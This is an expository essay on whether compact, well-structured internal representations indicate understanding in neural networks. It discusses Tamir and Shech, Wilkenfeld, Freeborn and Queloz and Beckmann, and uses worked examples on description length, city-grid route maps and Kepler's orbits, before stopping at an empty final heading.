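# Minimal structured representations as a criterion for understanding in learned models

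## What the criterion says

Philosophers and computer scientists both study whether a computer system that performs a task well also understands what the task is about, and what would count as evidence that it does. One proposal is that a system shows understanding to the degree that it stores the information its task needs in a compact, organised form that stays useful when things change. *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation* (Tamir and Shech, 2023) develops this idea for deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and draws on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as a kind of compression.

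Storage matters because correct answers are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) draws the usual contrast between knowing an isolated truth and understanding how things connect. A person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing else about rain. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one they have never seen before.

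*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few well-chosen questions can test a person's understanding of a concept: people misunderstand it in only a few, orderly ways. Somebody who thinks that a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A machine may go wrong in ways that no person does, and then correct answers to the same questions are little evidence that it understands. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models (programs that produce text by predicting what comes next) to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. Yet where a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time when it had to produce an example, and 40% of the time when it had to edit one. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB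 rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are little guide to how today's systems perform, but any of those systems could in principle still define a concept correctly and fail to use it.

More testing helps only up to a point. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults a model about a baffling case. The model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, but a model that relies on superficial cues could score the same, and the doctor is asking because this patient resembles no familiar case. The doctor is justified in trusting the answer only if something persists from the old cases to the new one, and finding it requires looking at the process inside the model.

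One could answer that competence is all anyone should care about. The philosopher Robert Brandom treats understanding as practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part of the notion worth keeping. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, resist the merger. Competence is a matter of what a system succeeds in doing, understanding a matter of how its inside is organised, and the two come apart in practice because an observer sees only a thin slice of anyone's performance, mostly under routine conditions. Brittle success looks just like the robust kind until conditions vary. (Brittleness is failure under changes that one would expect a system with understanding to handle.)

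### What a network stores

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the example of a network that labels pictures as cat or not cat. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels goes in as 784 numbers. Each unit (or "neuron") in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. These outputs become the inputs to another layer, and so on until the last layer gives a probability for each label.

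During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Engineers then try the network on test data, which are examples not used in training. If it does well on them, it has generalised. A network can instead succeed by memorisation, which means it relies on stored training examples, so the storage it needs grows with the number of examples.

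The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers in image networks may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. The numbers a hidden layer produces for a picture amount to a new description of it, in terms that the network learned in training and no engineer chose.

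Researchers differ on whether such numbers count as *representations*. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares the term across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and separates four things. An internal state can carry information; the information can be useful for the system's goals; it can be in a format that later stages can use; and it can affect what the system does. For instance, the signals that leave the retina contain information about which object is in view, but the rest of the brain can readily use that information only after much further processing. Computer scientists often require only that a state carry information about something. A claim about understanding also requires that the system use that state.

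### Description length

Compactness has a standard measure. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from a string of 10,000 binary digits that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times. Written out, the string takes 10,000 bits. Nearly all of that is redundancy, stored information that one could recover from the rest of what is stored, and one line of code prints the whole thing:

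`for i = 1 to 2500; print '0001'; next; halt`

The line has 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits per character. It is an example of compression, which means describing data in fewer bits by exploiting regularities. Lossy compression also discards detail. The results of ten thousand fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed this way, because the shortest program that prints them would have to contain the whole sequence.

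In general, let D be the data, M a model of the data, and L a length in bits. The model compresses the data when

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to specify whatever the model does not determine. For the repeating string, the sum is 344 + 0. Suppose we flip twenty of the digits at random. The program now needs a list of exceptions. Identifying one of the 10,000 positions takes 14 bits, so listing twenty positions, plus 14 bits to say how many there are, takes 294 bits. This brings the total to 638 bits, still far below 10,000. With 700 flipped digits, the program and its list would take 10,158 bits, more than the string written out.

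Both terms matter. A lookup table that contains every data point reduces L(D|M) to zero, but the table is as long as the data, so the total description is no shorter.

Most regularities a network learns are looser than a repeating pattern. Grünwald's example is a string with about four zeros for every one and no other order. A model that captures only this proportion assigns the string a probability P(D|M). Encoding the data given the model takes −log₂ P(D|M) bits, so a model that predicts the data better needs fewer bits. For 10,000 digits of this string, the total is roughly 7,200 bits.

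L(M) depends on the code used to state the model, and a hypothesis that is short in one code can be very long in another. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, which matters little for long strings but can decide the result for small samples. In addition, no program can find the shortest description of every data set. A network's description length therefore has to be estimated under a convention that can affect the result, whereas its test score can be measured directly.

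### Three factors

Tamir and Shech take three factors that count as evidence of understanding from the philosophical literature and illustrate them with a child who learns to identify cats. The behavioural factor is reliable and robust task performance. Reliability means success in more instances of the same task, such as identifying a cat the child has never seen. Robustness means success in a new but related type of task, such as picking out cats in cartoons. The second factor, information relevance, is the ability to represent "the relevant and only the relevant information" for a task, so that the child can still identify a cat when it wears a new collar. The third, well-structured representation, is the ability to organise this information in minimal form so that it works in the task, "even or especially under perturbations".

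A network's error on test data measures its reliability, and the amount of further training it needs for a new task measures its robustness. Measuring the other two requires examining the hidden layers to see how much of the input a layer retains and how far it separates independent factors.

The definition of a well-structured representation combines minimality (the representation keeps nothing beyond what its task needs), structure (its parts and relations correspond to parts and relations in the thing represented) and stability (it stays useful when something changes). All three occur together in the examples that Tamir and Shech use, a driver with a map and a logician who can rebuild a proof, but a representation can have one of these properties without another. A zip file is much smaller than the astronomy textbook inside it, but its parts correspond to repeated strings of letters rather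 than to anything the textbook describes. Two copies of a well-organised table are as structured as one copy but twice as long. A lookup table that lists the right answer for every variation anybody might try is stable over those variations but is neither small nor organised.

Even "minimal" has two meanings. It can mean leaving out information the task does not need, such as the colour of the cat's collar, which is the same as information relevance. It can also mean removing redundancy without losing any information, such as by replacing 2,500 copies of 0001 with an instruction to repeat it 2,500 times.

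Tamir and Shech call their factors *indicative* of understanding, not *constitutive* of it. If compact storage constituted understanding, as Wilkenfeld holds, then having enough of it would be understanding, and one clear case of understanding without it would refute the theory. An indicator is evidence that other evidence can override, as when a fever suggests an infection but further tests rule it out. Tamir and Shech choose the weaker word because philosophers disagree about which features constitute understanding, and because many accounts reserve it for a thinker or a person, a status that Tamir and Shech do not claim for any network. Since this evidence comes in degrees, they can compare systems without first settling either matter. They imagine a gate that should open only for cats. A heat sensor tuned to the warmth of a cat and a trained image network might both operate it tolerably.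 A cat-sized dog would get past the sensor but perhaps not the network, whose hidden layers could separate the features of cats from those of dogs. That would put the network closer than the sensor to a human gatekeeper's understanding, even if neither has it.

Because the criterion is only an indicator of understanding, a counterexample cannot refute it outright, but can only show that it is unreliable in some class of cases. The proposal's value therefore depends on how regularly minimality, structure and stability occur together in systems that we have other reasons to credit with understanding.

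### A definition with a stability test

Freeborn proposes an actual definition, though a deliberately thin one that requires neither consciousness nor language. An agent system S has *systematic understanding* of a property p of a target system T insofar as four conditions hold:

1. S contains a part, M, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T.
2. M systematically tracks p without memorising it.
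3. Bridge principles connect the terms of M with those of T. These are stable links, such as the procedure that turns a scene into input numbers.
4. S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

One of Freeborn's experiments illustrates the criterion. A small network with 4,481 parameters trains on 262,144 points in space and learns a quantity that equals zero on the surface of a doughnut and nowhere else. No training example mentions holes, yet the surface reconstructed from the trained network has a single hole through it, as the doughnut does. Here T is the doughnut-shaped surface, p is its having one hole, and M is the function that the network has learned. Under the bridge principles, the three inputs represent a location and the output represents an estimate of the quantity there. The derivation condition is less clear. Freeborn requires that the system itself produce the answer,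 not an investigator who inspects it afterwards. But the main text counts the procedure that extracts the surface as part of the system, while a footnote treats it as the human investigator's tool. If the boundary of the system is this unclear in a toy case, it will not be easier to draw in a large one.

Freeborn offers two checks for the condition against memorising. The first is compression. If a system has found a regularity, its description should not have to grow in proportion to the number of training examples. The doughnut network has one parameter for every 58 examples, too few to store each example separately. But a network can also pass this check by learning a shortcut. For example, a network that recognises an animal by its usual background has compressed its training pictures, and fails when the animal appears somewhere else.

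Hence the second check, which is a test of stability. Choose a family Π of changes that leave p as it is, and write p̂(S,ω) for the system's prediction in a situation ω. A system that has not merely memorised must satisfy, at least to some degree,

p̂(S,ω) ≈ p̂(S,π(ω)) for every ω in the intended domain and every π in Π.

The prediction should not change when only things that should not matter change. For a cat recogniser, Π might contain changes of background and lighting. Passing this test proves little by itself, since a program that answers "cat" to everything also passes. The requirement that M be an adequate model has to ensure accuracy.

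Whoever applies the criterion has to choose Π, and the right choice depends on the task. Π should include mirror reversal if the task is to spot cats, but not if it is to tell *b* from *d*. Freeborn concedes in a note that what counts as preserving the structure depends on one's interests. The choice can also make the test uninformative. If Π contains only the identity transformation, every lookup table passes. If it contains every possible transformation, including replacing a cat with a dog, only a system that gives the same answer to every input can pass.

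*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) states the general point formally. No worthwhile guarantee of robustness holds over an unrestricted family of changes, and a robustness claim is incomplete unless it specifies the family. The theorem as printed is valid only if the guarantee allows no failures; with a tolerance of 5%, a change would break the guarantee only if it spoiled more than 5% of the tasks. A robustness claim must still specify its family of changes in either case.

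Freeborn measures the degree of understanding by how much stable structure a system compresses and by how wide a range of changes its predictions hold under. These are two separate scales, with no rule for weighing one against the other. Freeborn expects them to rise together because a compressed representation discards the accidental details that would make it fragile. This is plausible for changes to irrelevant details, which are the only changes the formula covers.

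### Three kinds of perturbation

Tamir and Shech use the word more broadly. Their perturbations include a closed road, a proof step that a student forgets, and small shifts in a hidden layer's values. These call for different responses, as the cat gate can show.

| What changes | The correct answer | What one would expect from understanding | At the cat gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail in the input | Stays the same | The same answer | The cat wears a new collar |
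| The world or the task | May change | The new correct answer, with little or no new learning | The owner now wants to admit rabbits too |
| The stored representation | Stays the same | The same answer, or a repair | Someone deletes a tenth of the network's weights |

Compact storage helps with some of these more than others. It clearly helps with irrelevant detail, because a representation that never recorded the collar can't be misled by it. When the task changes, the effect depends on what the compression removed. To extend the string of 0001s to 12,000 digits, we only have to change 2500 to 3000 in the program, whereas the written-out list stops at digit 10,000. But discarded detail may turn out to matter. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a rat looking for the way through a maze has no use for the texture of the walls until it needs a good place to climb out. The minimal representation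 therefore depends on the task family, which is the range of tasks and conditions the representation has to serve.

Compactness can be a disadvantage when the stored representation is damaged. A reader can correct a single wrong digit in the written-out list from its neighbours. But changing one digit of the program's quoted string, from 0001 to 0101, makes 2,500 digits of the output wrong, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the rest of the program because compression removed the redundancy needed to find and repair it.

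## Memorised routes and a map, memorised proofs and a method

The short program for the string of 0001s was more fragile than the written-out list, but Daniel Wilkenfeld's case for compact storage in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) starts from an example that seems to suggest the opposite. He recalls a fellow graduate student who faced an exam on the soundness of a system of logic. (A system is sound if its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.) To save time, the student memorised the entire proof. If he had forgotten one step in the middle, even a trivial one, he would have been lost.

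A logician who understands the proof remembers the rules of the system, the meanings of its symbols and a strategy, rather than the proof itself. The strategy is to show that a one-line derivation can't go wrong and that no rule can introduce an error when it adds a line. Each rule then gives her a small case to check. For instance, many systems have a rule that lets her write "A and B" once she has both A and B. If A is true and B is true, "A and B" is also true, because that is what "and" means. If she forgets this case, she can work it out again in seconds.

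The logician is safer than the student partly because she has less to forget. Suppose the memorised proof has 100 steps, the logician stores 10 items, and each person has a 1% chance of forgetting any given step or item during the exam. The student then remembers everything 37% of the time and the logician 90% of the time. But each item she stores matters more. Wilkenfeld grants that a logician who suddenly forgot the rules of the system would be in much the same trouble as the student. Compression makes a damaging loss rarer but more serious, so the proof and the program don't really conflict.

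### Compression and manipulability

Before a mid-term, Wilkenfeld's students may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including a derivation of De Morgan's laws that runs to 20 or 30 steps. He still understands logic better. What he has is a "representational kernel", a small stock of basic facts and rules, along with the ability to generate the rest. On his account, having these is what understanding consists in. The definition is comparative. In a given context, one person understands something better than another to the extent that

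- she has a representation of it and a process for unpacking that representation,
- the two together can generate more information of the kind that is useful in that context, including some information about what is relevant, and
- the representation is accurate and smaller.

Wilkenfeld measures size by description length, L(M) + L(D|M). For the logician, M is roughly the general strategy of the proof, and the rest comes from the rules of the particular system.

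Six years earlier, in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, Wilkenfeld (2013) defended a different definition. On that definition, a person understands something if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in useful ways. She must be able to make small changes that produce a new representation, one that helps her draw conclusions about the thing or act on it. The context determines which conclusions and actions matter. Understanding the soundness proof, on this view, means being able to correct small mistakes in it and perhaps adapt it to another system of logic.

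The two definitions often agree, since someone with the rules and the strategy can usually do both. Wilkenfeld still treats them as rivals, because he thinks a person can have either ability without compression, or compression without either ability. A student might memorise the proof along with long stretches of backup text to use whenever a step goes wrong. He could then repair mistakes, but the backup text would take up more storage than the proof. Wilkenfeld sees no way for the manipulability account to deny that this student understands. In the opposite case, a meticulous logician has compressed the proof and never makes a mistake in it. She is so convinced that classical logic is the only true logic that she neither wants to adapt the proof nor could. The manipulability account implies that she doesn't understand the proof, but Wilkenfeld thinks she does.

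The meticulous logician is the weaker example. The 2013 definition is about what a person *could* do, and since she knows the rules and the strategy, she could presumably fix a colleague's mistake even if she never makes one herself. Wilkenfeld has to stipulate that she can't adapt the method at all, and then it is unclear how well she understands it. The student with the backup text is harder to dismiss. What he has stored survives damage because it is longer than it needs to be, much as error-correcting codes protect a message by adding redundancy.

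Tamir and Shech's criterion requires both minimality, which comes from the compression account, and stability, which is closer to the manipulability account. The student with the backup text has stability without minimality, and the criterion doesn't specify which should count for more.

### Useless compression and the child

Some compression does not improve understanding. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, someone could remember a rule for that run and learn the rest by rote, which would save storage without improving their understanding of the proof. Wilkenfeld replies that his account concerns understanding in persons, so compression counts only if it would help a person reconstruct the information. Few people could store a proof as patterns of symbols. When people do use surface patterns, they often gain some understanding. For example, an artist who wants to know why a painting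 provokes a visceral reaction might benefit from storing its patterns of colour.

Wilkenfeld gives a similar answer to a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised for theories that treat understanding as explaining more with fewer basic patterns. Logicians can define all the usual connectives with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A|B means "not both A and B". "Not A" becomes A|A, and "A and B" becomes (A|B)|(A|B). A system built on the stroke needs fewer connectives and axioms than an ordinary one, but most people find it much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld says that working with it takes them brute memorisation.

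Both replies depend on the limits of human memory and attention, so they help little with machines. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) extends Wilkenfeld's account to AI systems generally, and cites evidence that neural networks work better when their design lets them discard information selectively. But Wilkenfeld remarks that a syntactic pattern is a fine way for a computer to encode a proof. If the account is to cover computers, it needs a criterion other than usefulness to a person to rule out the useless compressions. Tamir and Shech's requirement that the stored information be well organised is the obvious candidate.

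The other objection is that people can understand without compressing anything. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, though she has only one causal fact and can't derive anything more from it. Wilkenfeld answers that his account only ranks people by how well they understand. His daughter may have some understanding, but his wife understands his lateness better because she has sat through such meetings and can say what makes them overrun and how he probably felt. The ranking seems right, but it isn't clear that compression explains it. His wife also knows far more about meetings, and the example doesn't separate knowing more from storing that knowledge compactly.

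### Two drivers on a grid

We can measure the difference using Tamir and Shech's own example of two drivers. One has memorised directions between every pair of places in a city, while the other has learned a map of the roads connecting them. They argue that the driver with the map has less to remember, because the memorised directions repeat the same stretches of road many times, and that she can adapt more easily when a road is blocked.

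A city with 100 intersections in a 10 by 10 grid and two-way streets between neighbours has 180 street segments, 9 in each of the ten rows and ten columns. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible trips between different intersections, counting each direction separately. Over all ordered pairs of columns, the east–west distances add up to 330 blocks. Each pair of columns occurs with 10 × 10 combinations of rows, so the east–west total is 33,000 blocks. The north–south total is the same, so the lists of shortest routes contain 66,000 block-steps, or about 6.7 per trip.

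Each step is one of four directions and takes 2 bits, so the lists take 132,000 bits. A map that names both ends of every segment, at 7 bits per intersection, takes 180 × 14 = 2,520 bits. A fair comparison also has to include the method for finding a route on the map. If methods were not counted, someone could call the lists a "process" and claim that they take no storage. But the method is the same for every city, and the lists grow much faster than the map. In a 20 by 20 grid, the map has 760 segments, about four times as many, and the lists have 2,128,000 steps, about 32 times as many.

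If one street segment closes, every list that includes it stops working. Each of the 66,000 steps uses one of the 180 segments, so an average segment appears in 66,000/180 ≈ 367 lists. For about 330 of those trips, the driver with the map finds another route of the same length. The other 37 or so run along a single straight street, so she has to go round the block, which adds two blocks.

The driver with the lists has enough information to draw the whole map. Each of the 180 segments is the shortest route between its two ends, so it appears in his lists as a one-block trip. Tamir and Shech make the related point, in a note, that both drivers may have equally compressible information but only one has compressed it.

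Not every kind of compression would have helped him, though. Suppose he keeps only the first step of each list. If the lists agree wherever they overlap, he loses nothing, because at the next intersection he can look up the first step from there. This reduces his storage from 66,000 steps to 9,900. But he still drives the same routes, and a closed street still breaks 367 of them on average.

### The smallest map

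If a minimal representation keeps only what its task needs, the map with 180 segments may not be minimal. Suppose the task is to get from any place to any other by some route, not necessarily the shortest. Then 99 segments are enough, as long as they form a tree, a network with exactly one route between any two places. For example, the driver could learn all ten north–south streets and one east–west street near the middle. Her average trip would grow from 6.7 to 8.2 blocks. She would never need the other 81 segments, but they aren't strictly redundant, because nobody could infer them from the 99 she learned.

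Closing any segment of a tree cuts it in two. Closing a segment of the comb leaves the driver with no known route for an average of 821 of the 9,900 trips, more than twice the number that fail for the driver with the lists. She loses 5,000 trips if the middle segment of the cross street closes, or if she forgets that segment. The smallest map is therefore more brittle than the lists, and the 81 segments that the original task did not need make detours possible.

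She can get around a closure without all of them. A single loop of 100 segments can pass through all 100 intersections, and if any one segment closes, she can go round the other way. The loop has only one more segment than a tree, but the detours can be very long.

| Network the driver knows | Segments | Average trip | If any one segment closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comb | 99 | 8.2 blocks | Some places become unreachable |
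| Loop | 100 | 25.3 blocks | Every place is reachable, but some neighbours are 99 blocks apart |
| Full grid | 180 | 6.7 blocks | Every place is reachable, with at most 2 extra blocks |

Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, offers a way to describe this trade-off. He models what a person understands as a graph, a set of points joined by links, which the person can store in compressed form. The points and links can stand for anything, such as places and streets or causes and effects. One measure of how robust the person's understanding is would be the smallest number of links whose deletion disconnects the graph. This number is one for the comb and two for the full grid, where deleting the only two streets at a corner cuts that corner off.

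That count is the same for the loop and the full grid, since two deletions can disconnect either one. Morales Carbonell mentions a finer measure, algebraic connectivity. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of the number of links at each point and A is the matrix showing which points are linked. It is zero when the graph is disconnected, about 0.098 for the full grid, and about 0.004 for the loop. Morales Carbonell suggests that, other things being equal, a more connected graph could amount to more understanding, and that in some cases such properties could matter more than compression.

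His model also shows that a smaller graph can take longer to describe. In one scheme he describes, a person stores a general summary of the graph plus a list of corrections. For the city, the summary could be "every intersection connects to its nearest neighbours", which generates all 180 segments. A closed street adds one correction. An irregular tree has fewer segments than the grid but takes longer to describe, because the driver has to record which segments belong to it. In a city this regular, the driver can have a very short description and keep every detour. A real city has one-way streets and dead ends, so she would have to choose how much detail to keep. Morales Carbonell accepts that what makes a good summary depends on the task.

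### Choosing the task family

On the grid, the minimal number of segments depends on the task family. If the family contains only trips with no closures, and any route will do, the smallest sufficient network has 99 segments. If the family also includes the closure of any single segment, the network needs 100. If the driver must always find the shortest route, it needs all 180 even without closures, because each segment is the only one-block route between its ends. A family that includes closures and limits the length of detours needs between 100 and 180.

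Wilkenfeld finds the same dependence when fitting curves to 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic with some random error. A tenth-degree polynomial, which has eleven coefficients, might follow these points closely. The quadratic has only three coefficients, but recovering the points exactly from it would also require storing 22 errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the tenth-degree curve gives more understanding of "these data and no other", but the quadratic is better for knowing how the data fit into the wider world, because it predicts new points more accurately.

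One could accept this dependence. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* defends a later version of the manipulability account, on which understanding is the ability to manipulate a representation to satisfy whatever interests are salient in the context. On this account, the representation doesn't have to be accurate. The comb would serve well for someone who only wants to cross an undisturbed city. But two observers with different interests could then reach opposite verdicts on the same driver without either being wrong.

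Including the closures in the task family removes the conflict between minimality and stability in Tamir and Shech's criterion, because the task now requires the streets that make detours possible. But coping with a closure is then part of doing the task, so stability is no longer separate evidence. Expanding the family also risks making the criterion circular. If a compact system fails some test, a defender can always say that the test belonged in the family all along and that the system was too small for it, so the criterion could never turn out to be wrong. To avoid this, investigators have to fix the family before they look at the results, as they could when using detours to test a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes.

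The choice of family is less arbitrary than this may suggest, because one can widen the family and compare how much storage each representation needs. A driver who relies on lists needs a new set for each of the 180 possible closures, or nearly 12 million steps in total. If two streets may close at once, there are 16,110 combinations, and the lists grow to more than a billion steps, while the map still has 180 segments. Whoever chooses the family still decides which changes to include, but a representation like the map can cover many more of them with almost no extra storage, which memorisation can't do.

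The correspondence between map and city explains this better than compression does. Queloz and Beckmann argue in their reply to Wilkenfeld that understanding produces compression but isn't the same thing. On their view, a person who understands has a mental model that maps how things are related, and compression is the "representational shadow" of that model. The drivers fit this description. Each street in the city corresponds to one line on the map, so when a street closes, the driver crosses out that line and looks for another route. The table of first steps also compresses the lists, but it spreads each street over 55 entries on average, and correcting them requires a detour that the table doesn't supply.

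## Planetary orbits: which compressions count as understanding

The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the planets' positions in the sky, and Johannes Kepler reduced these records to three laws. A planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's semi-major axis (half the ellipse's longest diameter), so planets on larger orbits take longer to go round. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with an imaginary stenographer who copies Brahe's tables in shorthand. Both shorten the tables, as the map and the table of first steps both shorten the driver's lists of routes, but only Kepler could calculate where Venus would be next month.

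The number of bits saved doesn't reveal this difference between the stenographer's shorthand and Kepler's laws. Suppose a table has 1,000 entries like "longitude 203 degrees 41 minutes", where a minute is a sixtieth of a degree. Each entry has 32 characters, so the table takes 256,000 bits. There are only 360 × 60 = 21,600 possible longitudes, so a good shorthand needs 15 bits per entry, or 15,000 in all. If Kepler's laws typically miss by about 2 minutes, recording the errors takes roughly 3 bits per entry, or 3,000 in all, and stating the laws and the orbits of Earth and Mars might take another 2,000. The shorthand has then saved 241,000 bits, and the laws save only 10,000 more. The difference appears when somebody adds a new observation. Recording it in shorthand takes another 15 bits, the same as every earlier entry, but with Kepler's laws it takes only 3, because the laws already predict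 most of it.

### Is comprehension compression?

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote in 2006 that "comprehension is compression", which Queloz and Beckmann quote as the motto of a large tradition in computer science. The tradition rests on a real connection between compression and prediction. Better predictions allow shorter descriptions, so a good predictor can serve as a compressor, and vice versa. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network trained to predict the next word must therefore extract the facts behind the text. To predict who is guilty at the end of a detective story, for example, the network needs some grasp of that story's particular facts, lies and motives.

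Queloz and Beckmann accept that compression and understanding are connected but, as in their reply to Wilkenfeld, not that the two are identical. They define understanding a domain as having a mental model that preserves its relations and helps one predict and compress data from it. Compression follows from having the model, because one doesn't have to store what one can predict. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate and applicable to a wider range of data.

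This definition explains why Kepler and the stenographer differ even though both compress. Kepler's model preserves relations between the planets and the Sun, while the stenographer's preserves relations between marks on a page. A clear case of understanding without any compression would refute this definition, as it would Wilkenfeld's account but not Tamir and Shech's.

### How much simplicity is worth

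Their formula for what a learner should minimise looks much like the description length of the first section:

L(D|M) + λL(M)

The only addition is λ, the weight on simplicity, and with λ = 1 the formula is the ordinary description length. A higher λ favours simpler models, and a lower one allows more complexity for the sake of accuracy. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set λ high, and an ethnographer studying what is particular to one culture may have reason to set it low. Ideally D would be future data, but a learner has only past data, so a model can score well by exploiting a coincidence that won't recur.

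In the example of Brahe's tables, the laws take 2,000λ bits plus 3 for each observation, and the shorthand takes 15 for each observation. With 1,000 observations, the laws have the lower total as long as λ is below 6. With only 100 observations, λ must be below 0.6, so an astronomer who set λ at 1 would do better to keep the table. A preference for simplicity therefore favours laws over tables only up to a point, and if λ is high enough, having no model at all gives the lowest total.

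A larger or more varied data set can justify a longer model. Kepler's laws describe planets well, but leave comets, tides and falling stones unexplained. Newton's laws cover all of these, so their advantage grows as D expands. But a very large data set can also justify a model too large for anyone to state or remember. Queloz and Beckmann therefore separate a model's simplicity from its predictive power, which gives four forms of understanding.

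| | Predicts weakly | Predicts well |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple model** | Schematic: a historian's account of why wars break out | Elegant: Newton's laws |
| **Complex model** | Nascent: Brahe's tables | Opaque: large neural networks and climate models |

Queloz and Beckmann attribute the human taste for elegance partly to limited memory, but mostly to social life. Experts have to show quickly that they deserve trust, and teachers have to pass on what they understand through conversation, which can convey only limited information. Both tasks are easier with a few principles than with many fine adjustments. A network trained only to predict is under neither pressure, so Queloz and Beckmann expect its understanding to be opaque.

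Opaque understanding still counts as understanding on their definition. This weakens the case for including minimality in a criterion for machine understanding, because a small model may reflect the need to explain oneself to others rather than understanding itself. L(M) still matters for avoiding overfitting, which means treating accidents of the training data as regularities. But a network's size alone would then be weak evidence that it fails to understand.

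### Zip files, the Sheffer stroke and practical wisdom

One objection is that a program can compress a text into a zip file without understanding anything. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does exploit structure, but only shallow structure. The repetitions it finds amount to a crude set of probabilities for what comes next. Computer scientists have used an ordinary file compressor to generate new data, with noisy results. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because the same data can contain many kinds of regularities, and a compressor may exploit any of them.

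The reply is plausible, but accepting it means giving up most of what made Chaitin's claim attractive. If every compression reflects a grasp of some structure, the interesting question is which structure, and we can't answer it by counting bits. Queloz and Beckmann likewise say we have to find out whether language models have compressed relations among words or among the things the words describe. They add that structure in the words can be deep too. English grammar, for example, is a much deeper regularity than the frequency of the letter *e*.

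The Sheffer stroke raises a different problem, since it makes logic shorter to state but harder to use. The logician Jean Nicod even derived the whole of propositional logic from a single axiom written with it. Wilkenfeld's answer appealed to the limits of human memory. Queloz and Beckmann instead say that the stroke makes L(M) smaller and L(D|M) larger, because every ordinary inference takes longer to write. For example, "A if and only if B" needs one connective in ordinary logic, and their translation of it needs eleven strokes:

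((A|(B|B))|(B|(A|A)))|((A|(B|B))|(B|(A|A)))

A shorter translation exists, (A|B)|((A|A)|(B|B)), but it still uses the connective five times. For someone who studies logic itself, though, the discovery that one connective is enough is a real advance. Whether the compression counts as understanding depends on the task family, as it did for the drivers.

Their accounting of description length isn't quite convincing. A logician who starts with the stroke can define "and", "or" and the rest once, in a few lines, and then write every later inference as briefly as anyone else. The total description length hardly changes. The bare stroke is hard to use because each formula takes effort to unpack, and the objective measures only length. Queloz and Beckmann do list ease of manipulation among the pressures on understanding, and that seems to be the better explanation.

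A third worry comes from Aristotle, for whom a person with practical wisdom sees what a situation calls for without applying any rule she could state. If such wisdom is hard to put into principles, it may look like understanding without compression. Queloz and Beckmann answer that a model can be tacit, like a chess grandmaster's sense of a position. The wise person notices what matters in a new predicament and anticipates which response will help, without remembering every detail of every past one. They take the transfer of her judgement to new cases as evidence of compression.

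A judge could cope with new cases without compressing the old ones. He could remember every case in full and give each new one the verdict of the most similar old one. His success would depend on a good sense of which cases are similar, not on storing less. It is difficult to tell whether a person is compressing cases or comparing them with remembered ones. With neural networks, researchers can choose the data, control the training and look inside afterwards, and several have done so with planetary orbits.

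### Two networks for Mars

Freeborn trained two networks on Brahe's own observations of Mars. These sparse data consist of 12 oppositions, when Mars stands opposite the Sun in the sky, and 10 other dates with measurements that help locate Mars by triangulation.

The baseline network takes a date and gives a longitude and a latitude. Training in effect fits one curve to the longitudes and another to the latitudes. Freeborn credits this network with several regularities, including the retrograde loops in which Mars seems to travel backwards for some weeks. It is hard to see how the network could learn the loops from 12 oppositions, since oppositions are about 780 days apart and each loop contains only one. The curves also consist of straight segments, so beyond the last segment they continue in a straight line indefinitely, unlike the actual motion of Mars.

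The other network has Kepler's geometry built in. Its adjustable quantities are the size and orientation of an ellipse, the period, which is the time Mars takes to go round it, and the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets longer and thinner. Fixed rules then place Mars on the ellipse for a given date, subtract the Earth's position, and convert the resulting direction into a longitude and latitude. Training produced an eccentricity of about 0.096 and a period of about 687.05 days, compared with modern values of about 0.093 and 687 days.

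Most of this success came from the designer. Freeborn supplied the motion around the Sun, the ellipse, the law of equal areas and a simplified orbit for the Earth, and training supplied only the numbers. The eccentricity could have come out as zero, so the discovery that the orbit isn't a circle comes from Brahe's data. But the fit doesn't show that the orbit is an ellipse, because the network would have returned the best-fitting ellipse even if Mars had moved along an egg-shaped curve, which Kepler considered before he settled on the ellipse.

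Freeborn concedes that one could credit the understanding to the larger system, including its built-in assumptions, rather than to the network. He also points out that Kepler didn't search all possible curves either. But Kepler chose which curves to try and gave up the ones that failed, and Freeborn's network could do neither. Measuring description length raises the same issue. The Keplerian network learns only a handful of numbers, but the geometry that gives them meaning is also part of the model, just as the driver with the map also has to store a method for finding a route.

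### A transformer that predicts orbits

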